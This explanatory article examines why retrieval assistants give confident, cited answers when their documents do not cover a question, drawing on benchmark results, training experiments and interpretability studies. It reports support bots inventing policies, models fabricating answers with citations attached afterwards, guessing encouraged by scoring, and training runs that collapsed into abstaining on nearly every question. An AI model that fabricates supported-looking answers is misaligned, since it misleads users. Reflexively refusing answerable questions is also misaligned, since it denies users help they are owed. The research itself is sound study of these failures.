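# Why retrieval assistants give confident, cited answers on topics their documents and instructions do not cover

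## What a retrieval assistant does when a question falls outside its documents

A retrieval assistant is a language model that answers questions from passages found by searching a document collection. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It lets an organisation put a chat interface on material that was not in the model's training data, such as manuals, project reports and internal policies. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, ranks RAG among the most successful professional uses of language models. Weber writes that retrieval reduces fabrication and makes the supporting documents explicit, so that readers can check the answer against them.

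Both benefits depend on the documents containing the answer. When they do not, the assistant should abstain, which means saying that the available information does not support an answer. Instead, it often gives a fluent, confident reply and cites a source for it.

Customer-service bots have made this kind of error in public. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that Sam, a support bot at the AI code editor company Cursor, invented a company policy. The false policy circulated on Hacker News and Reddit before co-founder Michael Truell told users that it did not exist and that they could use the product on multiple machines. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy the airline did not have. Whether or not those two bots searched documents first, a retrieval assistant can fail in the same way, and a citation makes its error harder to spot.

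### From the question to the cited answer

A hypothetical retailer runs an assistant on its website, and a customer asks it whether she can return a mattress. The returns policy has separate rules for clothing, electronics and bed linen, but it has no general rule for other items and doesn't mention mattresses.

Before she types anything, software splits the retailer's documents into chunks, which are short stretches of text. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers, gives a default of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per chunk, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 400. An embedding model, a neural network separate from the one that will write the answer, turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts close in meaning get vectors that point in similar directions. A database stores the vectors.

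When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system scores the chunks against it. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's vector. The score is 1 when the two point the same way and falls as they diverge. The system keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, where k is chosen by the developer. Weber notes that the language model plays no part in the search in this basic form. More elaborate "agentic" assistants let the model decide what to look up.

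Semantic search returns the k highest-ranked passages whatever the collection contains. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks the requested page, as semantic search never does. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, one naming Neil Armstrong scores 43%, and one about a delicious moon cake scores 28%. If the collection lacked the first two sentences, the search would rank the moon cake sentence first.

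A developer can set a minimum score. OpenAI's listed defaults for its file-search tool allow up to 20 chunks into the prompt and set the minimum ranking score at 0, so no chunk is excluded just for matching poorly. A stricter threshold would remove the moon cake but help little with the mattress question, because a paragraph on returning bed linen and a page on mattress delivery are both close in meaning to what the customer asked. The score measures closeness of topic, and the retailer's documents cover the topic but lack one fact within it.

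Chen and colleagues distinguish relevant passages from sufficient context, meaning retrieved passages that contain enough information to answer the question. Suppose a user asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, and the search returns one passage naming the director as Bong Joon-ho and another about an award the film won. Both are relevant, but neither gives his birth date. A passage that does might exist in the collection but have ranked too low to be retrieved. If none of the sources the assistant is supposed to use contains the date, the question is a knowledge gap. The model receives only the retrieved passages, so the prompt alone does not show whether the search failed or there is a knowledge gap, and in either case the model lacks grounds for an answer.

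The system now assembles the prompt by combining the retrieved chunks and the customer's question with the system prompt, the standing instructions the retailer gives the model before any customer speaks. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)*, written for a product Microsoft is now retiring, describes the whole sequence in six steps. The system works out what to search for, retrieves chunks, filters out weak matches, reranks the rest, puts the best into the prompt, and has the model generate a response with citations.

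That response draws on both the text in the prompt and parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights. Nothing in the prompt prevents the model from using its parametric knowledge. Microsoft's product has a setting that is meant to restrict answers to the customer's own data, but according to its documentation, the setting "isn't a hard switch" and only encourages the model to stay within that data.

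The model generates the citation along with the answer. Microsoft advises developers whose answers sometimes lack references to add an instruction demanding them, but none of the six steps checks that a cited chunk supports the sentence beside it. So the customer may read that she can return her mattress within 30 days, followed by a working link to the returns policy, where the 30-day rule is for bed linen. She cannot tell whether the model stretched that rule to cover mattresses or drew the answer from what it had learned about shops in general and added the link afterwards. The second case would be a post-rationalised citation, which is a source attached after the answer was formed, to a passage the answer did not depend on.

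### What a good answer would be

The right response depends on the assistant's instructions as well as its documents. A topic rule specifies what to answer or do on a particular subject. The retailer might write that it takes mattresses back only if they are faulty. An abstention rule instructs the model to decline, or say it doesn't know, when the documents do not support an answer.

The table combines each of these instructions with three states of the documents. When the documents cover the question, the returns page allows customers to return only faulty mattresses, which is consistent with the topic rule. The documents contradict each other when they also include an older help article with a promise of a 14-day trial.

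| Instructions | Documents cover the question | Documents are silent | Documents contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic rule | Give the rule's answer and cite the returns page | Give the rule's answer and cite no document | Give the rule's answer and cite only the page that agrees with it |
| Abstention rule only | Answer from the returns page and cite it | Abstain: state that the policy does not mention mattresses, and refer the customer to staff | Report both versions with their sources, and refer the customer to staff |
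| Neither | Answer from the returns page and cite it | Abstain in the same way, since knowledge of other shops cannot settle this shop's policy | Report both versions with their sources, and refer the customer to staff |

When the documents don't cover a question and no topic rule applies, an abstention rule doesn't change what a good answer is, but it can greatly change what models do. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models reference texts that often covered only some parts of a three-part question. Without any instruction on how to use the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding a one-sentence abstention rule lowered the rates to 0% and 6%. This was a small pilot, and one person wrote all 30 cases.

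Mohammadi's scoring rules also work for questions that the documents cover only in part. For example, a student might ask an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the course needs and whether a certain grade average is enough, when the material covers only the first two. A good answer uses the material for those and says that it cannot settle the grade average. An answer that leaves out the grade average also passes. An unsupported claim still counts as a claim when it is hedged, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on X". Overstating the source counts too, as when the material says most programmes require an English score of 6.5 and the assistant gives 6.5 as the score needed. By these rules, the 30-day mattress answer would fail even if it first admitted that the policy was unclear.

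### Wrong answers and unsupported answers

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) separates two failures that people often group together as hallucination. A factual hallucination is a wrong answer, while a grounding violation is an answer the system's documents don't support, whether or not it is true. An answer can also be wrong but fully supported, as when an assistant faithfully repeats an out-of-date returns page.

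A retrieval assistant can give a correct answer that its documents don't support. Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial retrieval products on 1,000 factual questions, using a collection of one web document per question. They found that the collection lacked the answers to 18 of the questions. Over three rounds, the product built on Google's Gemini answered those 18 questions in 53 of 54 trials, and 33 of the 53 answers were correct. An ordinary accuracy score would count all 33 as correct, although the documents supported none of them.

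When the documents don't cover a question about public facts, the model can often answer correctly from its training. The training data is unlikely to include a particular contract, medical record or shop's internal policy, so an assistant that still answers questions about these has no source for a correct answer. In that setting, Do Rosario and colleagues expect confident fabrication. They present this as a hypothesis that they did not test, and they work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three products. Their reasoning still seems sound, because a specific answer can be right only by luck when neither the documents nor the model's weights contain the fact.

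An unsupported answer is also a problem when it happens to be right. Mohammadi points out that a reader who gets supported and unsupported statements in one reply cannot tell which came from the source. The mattress customer who relies on "30 days" is trusting the retailer's word for something the retailer never wrote, even if the staff later honour it.

### Three replies to the same question

Models can respond very differently to a gap in their documents. DeclineCraft, a benchmark about the video game *Minecraft*, includes questions on items newer than its document collection (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026). In one of these questions, the first example in the paper, a player riding across the plains asks how many armor points copper horse armor will provide. The answer is 4. The game's wiki gained a page on copper horse armor on 29 July 2025, but the collection stops at 31 March, so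 the search returns pages that list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

Google's Gemma 4 31B abstained, replying that the context did not contain the answer and that answering would require information on whether copper horse armor exists, since the text listed only the other four kinds.

Alibaba's Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game", so it would provide 0 points. It then offered the 7 points of golden horse armor, in case the player had meant that. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial, in which the model states that something does not exist when it only lacks information about it. They count it as a failure even if the item was absent from the game at the collection's cut-off, because the model had no information about whether that was still true when the player asked. The retailer's assistant would make the same error if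 it told the customer that the shop does not sell mattresses. The customer would recognize the error because she had bought one, but another piece of software acting on the reply might not.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B made up a figure of 8 points when it answered without retrieval, but declined to answer when the retrieved passages were in its prompt.

A reply can also mix these forms, for example by stating that the sources lack the requested item and then giving a similar item's value as the likely answer. Thakur and colleagues label such a reply an answer, much as Mohammadi still counts a hedged claim as a claim.

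All three models had an abstention rule in their prompts, so including the rule did not guarantee abstention. The prompts also allowed the models to use parametric knowledge. Thakur and colleagues are more permissive about this than Do Rosario and colleagues because they accept answers from memory and expect abstention only when neither the model's memory nor the documents contain the answer. In the mattress case, both standards require abstention, since the retailer had made no rule for the model to learn in training.

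### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations of why models deny or invent where they should abstain:

- Models guess because the scoring that shapes their training and selection rewards a lucky guess and gives nothing for an abstention.
- Models register internally that they lack the answer, but fail to act on it when they write the reply.
- Passages that are close to the question but lack the answer prompt the model to answer anyway.
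- Models fill in what their instructions leave out, because nobody has told them what to do when the documents run out.

These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions. If missing instructions are the main cause, an explicit abstention rule should remove most of the problem. If related passages are the cause, the rule should work worst when those passages are closest to the question. Greater size and longer reasoning might help a model act on a gap it already detects, but they should help little if developers train and select models using scoring that rewards guesses. The explanations also differ on whether further searching would help, since it may find the missing fact or only add more text that resembles it.

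There is a separate dispute over whether a citation records where an answer came from or the model adds it because its instructions ask for one. All four explanations do not easily account for contradictory documents, because the prompt then contains two answers and the model has to report a conflict rather than a missing answer.

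## The view that models guess because scoring rewards guessing

The fullest statement of this view is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, leaves it prone to plausible errors about facts that the text rarely mentions. Post-training, in which developers adjust how the model behaves, could teach it to abstain on those facts. But the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses looks better.

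In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, which few texts contain, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

### Why pretraining leaves errors on rare facts

Pretraining pushes the probability a model assigns to each possible piece of text towards that text's frequency in the training data. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn from examples. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't work out someone's birthday from other people's if it wasn't in the training data. But that data does contain many sentences that give a date.

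Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical bound by comparing two tasks, generating a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. For the judging task, they take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can act as the judge: it counts a statement as valid if it assigns that statement a probability above a fixed cut-off. A model that seldom generated errors would therefore also be a good judge, and where good judging is impossible, the model must generate errors:

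generation error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The ratio |V|/|E| is small for birthdays, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off with the share of the training text those statements make up. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

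The bound gives a rough minimum error rate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of a sample that had appeared only once. A large number of facts that appear once suggests that many more never appeared in the training data at all.

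This does not make errors inevitable. A program that answered only from a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a very poor model of ordinary text. Errors come from imitating text well, and post-training can make a model imitate text less closely so that it abstains more often.

The mattress question is an extreme case because no training text could contain the answer. The model was still trained on hundreds of other shops' policies, so it assigns "30 days" a relatively high probability.

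### When a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an admission of ignorance could score below a passable reply containing made-up facts.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and subtracts k points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

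p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if p − k(1 − p) ≥ 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + k) ≥ k, and therefore

p ≥ k/(k + 1)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 4 to 80%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

An assistant with a 30% chance of correctly guessing the answer to each of 100 questions its documents don't cover will get about 30 right and 70 wrong if it answers them all. With no penalty for wrong answers (k = 0), it scores about 30, while a model that always abstains scores 0. With a penalty of four points per wrong answer (k = 4), its score falls to about 30 − 4 × 70 = −250. At these odds, even a half-point penalty would make abstaining the better choice.

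OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini leads by two percentage points. If each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

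The same figures also limit the claim. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on this test, so accuracy scores do not settle every decision a developer makes. According to the post, evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but do set the wrong incentives. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strongly those incentives shape a particular model, because that depends on what its developer rewarded in training.

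Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state a confidence target. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With this penalty, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. For a target of 80%, the penalty is 4 points. They want established benchmarks, including programming tests such as SWE-bench, to adopt this approach, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh hundreds of others that reward guessing.

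They also apply the argument to retrieval. Searching can raise the chance of being right by finding the answer, but when the search fails, right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing over abstaining. If the documents don't contain the answer, the model has the same incentive to guess as it would without them.

This threshold, however, depends only on how likely an answer is to be true, whereas a retrieval assistant is also supposed to have support for it in the documents. A model that is 90% sure of a public fact from its parametric knowledge should answer under this threshold even when a wrong answer loses 4 points, but if the documents don't contain the fact, the answer is still a grounding violation. Penalties for wrong answers would discourage wild guesses about mattress policies, but they wouldn't stop an assistant from answering from reliable parametric knowledge. To discourage that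 too, the scoring has to penalise unsupported answers even when they are correct.

### Three products and 18 uncovered questions

Do Rosario and colleagues built a scoring scheme of that kind for their August 2026 test of three commercial products. For comparison, they put the same 1,000 questions to a model without retrieval. Each product searched the documents with its own software. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they could not.

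Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The majority verdict counted, and all three agreed on 98.9% of answers. Each grader came from the same model family as one of the products, and the majority vote reduces the resulting risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

The researchers call the 18 questions that the documents didn't cover knowledge-gap canaries.

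| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | gpt-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-5.4 |
| Correct, out of all questions | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% | 28.6% |
| Abstained | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Correct, when it answered | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 34.0% |
| Uncovered questions answered | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | Not applicable |
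| True answers among those | 6 of 12 (50%) | 33 of 53 (62%) | 6 of 9 (67%) | Not applicable |

The three products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they differed in how often they answered without support. Ordinary accuracy rewards the product that did this most, and Gemini ranks first on that measure partly because it almost never abstained.

Its guesses on the uncovered questions fit the arithmetic of the scoring view well. Its 33 true answers and 20 false ones would score 33 points with no penalty for mistakes, 13 with a penalty of 1 point per mistake, and −47 with a penalty of 4.

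Next, Do Rosario and colleagues ranked the products under four penalties. They counted every answer to an uncovered question as wrong, even if it was true. The scores below are averages per question, so a perfect product would score 1.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.904 | 0.875 | 0.815 |
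| 4 | 80% | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 |

OpenAI's product leads at every penalty, and Gemini falls from second place to third between a penalty of 4 and one of 9. These rankings depend partly on counting true but unsupported answers as errors. If those answers counted as correct, Gemini would lead OpenAI at a penalty of 1, by about 0.938 to 0.929, and would stay ahead of CustomGPT.ai at a penalty of 9, by about 0.70 to 0.67. OpenAI would still lead Gemini at the two highest penalties.

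The researchers gave OpenAI's and Gemini's products a system prompt that told them to rely on the documents and supplied wording for declining. They discovered only afterwards, from their logs, that the instruction to decline never reached CustomGPT.ai, whose platform does not accept a system prompt with each request. CustomGPT.ai still answered the fewest uncovered questions, while one of the two products told to decline answered 53 of 54.

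The test had only 18 uncovered questions, which came about by accident through gaps in the web pages the researchers had collected. Each was asked three times, which gives much less information than 54 different questions would. CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI's product differ by about one question, which is no evidence that either is better, but the gap between Gemini and the other two is far too large to dismiss in the same way. The researchers all work for CustomGPT.ai, but they published their logs, and their own product came last of the three at the main penalty of 4.

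### Rewarding abstention in training

If scoring causes the guessing, then changing only the score in training should change how often a model guesses. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One version of each model got +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. Another version got +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

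For each question, the model writes several replies, and the training method compares each reply's reward with the group's average. In a group with one abstention and one made-up answer, the two-way reward gives both −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. The three-way reward gives the abstention 0, which is above the group's average, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on similar questions. If the group also contains enough correct answers to raise the average above 0, abstaining becomes less likely.

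The table gives Wei and colleagues' average results over four question-answering benchmarks when the prompt included retrieved passages. The last column is what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None, prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
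| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None, prompt only | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Two-way reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three-way reward | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

This is the best direct evidence for the scoring view. Right-or-wrong grading almost eliminated the models' already rare abstentions, while a neutral score for abstaining restored them and cut wrong answers by more than half. The cautious versions also gave fewer correct answers than the versions trained on accuracy, by about 8 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen, so a developer who compared them on accuracy alone would choose the version that guesses.

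Other training experiments also support this view. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives full marks for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which are mostly about obscure people and things, and on 27.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

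The size of the reward for abstaining is hard to get right. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia over several steps before answering. When they trained it from scratch with a reward of 0.05 for abstaining and 1 for a correct answer, it abstained on 99.9% of questions. Abstaining is easier than searching well, so the model learned to abstain instead of trying to answer.

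*KARL* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to the group comparison. A model that is still weak produces many groups with no correct answer, and in those groups abstaining scores highest whenever it earns more than a wrong answer. That may also be why Wei and colleagues' simple reward worked, since their models already got more than a third of the questions right before training.

Zhang and colleagues first taught their model to search by having it imitate a stronger one. They then set the reward for abstaining separately for each question, at 1 − p^0.2, where p is how often the model had previously answered that question correctly. If it had been right 30% of the time, abstaining earns about 0.21, so answering has the higher expected reward. If it had been right 5% of the time, abstaining earns about 0.45 and has the higher expected reward. A further adjustment lowers this reward when the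 model abstains more than expected and raises it when the model abstains too little.

With this scheme, the model abstained on 19.2% of questions, up from 1.2%. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, so about a third were still wrong. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a more general remedy. It sets a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. This is equivalent to a penalty of c/(1 − c) for each error, so c = 0.8 matches the penalty of 4 in the test of commercial products. The paper proves that standard training methods barely change a model that almost always does the same thing, because the size of each correction shrinks in proportion to the chance that the model does anything else.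 A model that has drifted into always abstaining therefore gets almost no push to start answering again.

Their solution is to maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore still strongly pushes a model that has stopped succeeding to attempt answers, while the second term discourages errors. In one comparison with c = 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained in the standard way ended up abstaining on every training problem. When trained with the new objective, the same model solved 21% of them and abstained on 58%.

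Arora and colleagues also trained a single 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems at five levels of caution, each set by a different sentence in the prompt. These sentences ranged from an instruction to always attempt an answer to an instruction to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

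In Minesweeper, a model that earned points only for winning made more fatal mistakes when it was running out of moves and a safe move no longer earned anything. Rewarding the model for surviving without winning cut its losses from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised its wins from 67.4% to 77.4%.

None of these experiments gave the model documents to search, and a hard mathematics problem, unlike a knowledge gap, is one a more skilful model could solve. The closest test was AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that includes questions whose accompanying text omits information needed to answer them. Its standard measure, F1, combines the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted with the share of warranted abstentions that it made. The mathematics-trained model scored 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction and 0.677 with the most cautious one, compared with 0.590 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned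 model of the same size. Some of the caution therefore carried over to other subjects, although the effect varied between datasets.

### Differences between products and invented sources

Developers face much the same public benchmarks, so the scoring view can explain why guessing is so common. It cannot by itself explain why one product answered 53 of 54 uncovered questions and another answered 9. Developers may reward abstention to different degrees in training, and gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini show how far two models from one company can differ. The products also differ in ways unrelated to model training.

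In do Rosario and colleagues' logs, CustomGPT.ai abstained 289 times on questions that the documents did cover. It returned no citations in 258 of those cases, which the researchers interpret as empty search results. Gemini's search attached passages to almost every request, and Gemini almost always answered. An empty search result is a clear signal to abstain, and an assistant never gets that signal if its search always returns something. The researchers conclude that each product follows a policy for responding when evidence is thin, and a vendor can set much of that policy without retraining the model.

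The two systems that ran on gpt-5.4 had identical training, so comparing them gives a rough check. Without retrieval, the model abstained on only 16% of the 1,000 questions and got about 55% of them wrong. With retrieval and an instruction to decline, it abstained 42 of the 54 times it was asked an uncovered question. The questions and prompts differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the documents from that of the instruction. It does suggest that the way the model is deployed can largely override any habit of guessing it learned in training.

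A defender of the scoring view can accept this. A model trained on tests may treat a bare question as a test and guess, but behave differently when the prompt implies that mistakes have serious consequences. Arora and colleagues trained a model to do this, and such behavior would explain why a one-sentence instruction to decline stopped Claude Haiku 4.5's unsupported claims in Mohammadi's pilot. But Gemini also had an instruction to decline and still answered. The view allows for both outcomes and does not predict which models will decline.

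The view that models guess because scoring rewards guessing explains invented sources less well. A right-or-wrong grader compares the answer with a reference answer, so a guess of "30 days" scores the same with or without a link to the returns policy. Kalai and colleagues do not claim to explain invented sources, since their theory covers only what a model answers and whether it answers at all.

Yet wrong answers almost always come with sources. On questions that the documents covered, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and cited sources for 98% of them, and all 70 of Gemini's came with retrieved passages attached. Incentives would explain this only if citing were rewarded separately. Zhang and colleagues used such a reward, having a language model grade citation quality as well as correctness during training. A reward like this would encourage false citations if the grader only looked for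 a source, but discourage them if it checked whether the source supports the answer. The citations may also appear without any reward, if the product's software attaches whatever the search returned or the system prompt asks for a source with every answer.

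## The view that models register the gap but fail to act on it

On this view, when a model starts to write, it already carries a signal that it lacks the answer, but the signal is too weak or too late to stop it from answering. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a failure of control, not of knowledge. Training may have left the signal weak because scoring rewarded guesses.

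The evidence comes from interpretability research, which examines the numbers inside a model while it processes text. Most of these experiments had models answer questions from memory, with no documents in the prompt, so they bear on retrieval assistants only indirectly. The two that supplied passages had more mixed results.

### Known and unknown names

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Researchers look for directions in the space of hidden states that correspond to something a person can recognise. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions in the dictionary are called features, and a feature is active when the sum includes it.

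In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by the difference between the shares of known and unknown names on which it was active. Some features in the middle layers were active almost exclusively on one group, across all four types of name. One feature responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

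The researchers next changed the model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to the hidden state, which is known as steering:

new hidden state = x + αd

Here x is the original hidden state, d is the direction and α sets the strength. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. In one example, adding the known-name direction made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. They had found both directions in the base model, before the fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have reused a distinction from pretraining.

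In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from more interpretable features and followed which features activated or suppressed which others. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. When Claude was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppressed these features, and it apologised that it had no record of him. When it was asked about Michael Jordan, features for known names suppressed them, and it answered "Basketball". The researchers could make Claude invent a sport for Batkin, such as chess, by artificially activating the known-name features.

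The same mechanism can fail without interference. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the known-name features down far enough, Claude declined. Without interference, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's coauthors.

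Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls it a misfire when a name is familiar enough to switch off a model's default refusal but the model has no matching fact to report. The model still has to produce an answer, so it gives a plausible one based on what it does know. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, for example, it may name a famous deep learning paper because he works in that field.

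The mattress question could go wrong in the same way. Mattresses, shops and returns are all familiar, so a signal based on familiarity would favour answering even though the model has never seen this shop's rule. This is an extrapolation, because neither group of researchers put documents in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to push feature activity far beyond its normal level to get interesting effects.

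### The dispute over steering

The main objection is based on those large changes. Steering can push a feature to values it never takes on ordinary prompts, and at those values it may change behaviour through routes the model doesn't normally use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested this on the unknown-name feature that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. Steering at the published strength raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%, so the original effect was real.

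They then took 400 new questions and changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high value within its natural range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Setting it to the value that the published steering reaches, beyond any they saw on unedited prompts, raised abstention by 12 points.

A second test copied the feature's value between matched questions. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on unknown names than on known ones. If the feature caused this difference, copying its value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question should reproduce it. Doing this reproduced about 12% of the difference, and copying in the other direction removed about 7%. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

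The known-name feature failed a similar test. The same question can use a common name or a rare one, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* or BFP4F for a video game. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised Gemma's accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire hidden state from the common-name question to the rare-name one recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it.

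These results count against the two published features but do not show that models lack a usable signal. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, copying its natural value from unknown-name questions into known-name questions reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention. Copying the known-name value into unknown-name questions removed only 7%, so Llama still mostly abstained, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, the first change reproduced 27% of the difference and the second removed 61%. A familiarity signal can therefore affect abstention at ordinary strengths, but its role differs between models, and no single feature captures it.

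Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a related gap in Gemma 2 2B. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" alongside questions about real places and facts. From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier that read the hidden state perfectly separated the 50 invented names from the 50 real ones. But when they pushed the model along the direction that separated the two groups in its own activity, it invented answers more often. Pushing it along a detection direction built from typical opening words reduced inventions from about 70% to 40%.

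Both detection directions were nearly at right angles to a third direction, which promotes refusals. Galeone and colleagues caution against using this to explain why detection does not lead to refusal, because they found similarly large angles for a behaviour that is easy to steer. The angle therefore does not predict whether steering will work, and the failed steering attempt is better evidence. The study's invented names were also easy to spot from their sound, although the model separated obscure real names from famous ones almost as well.

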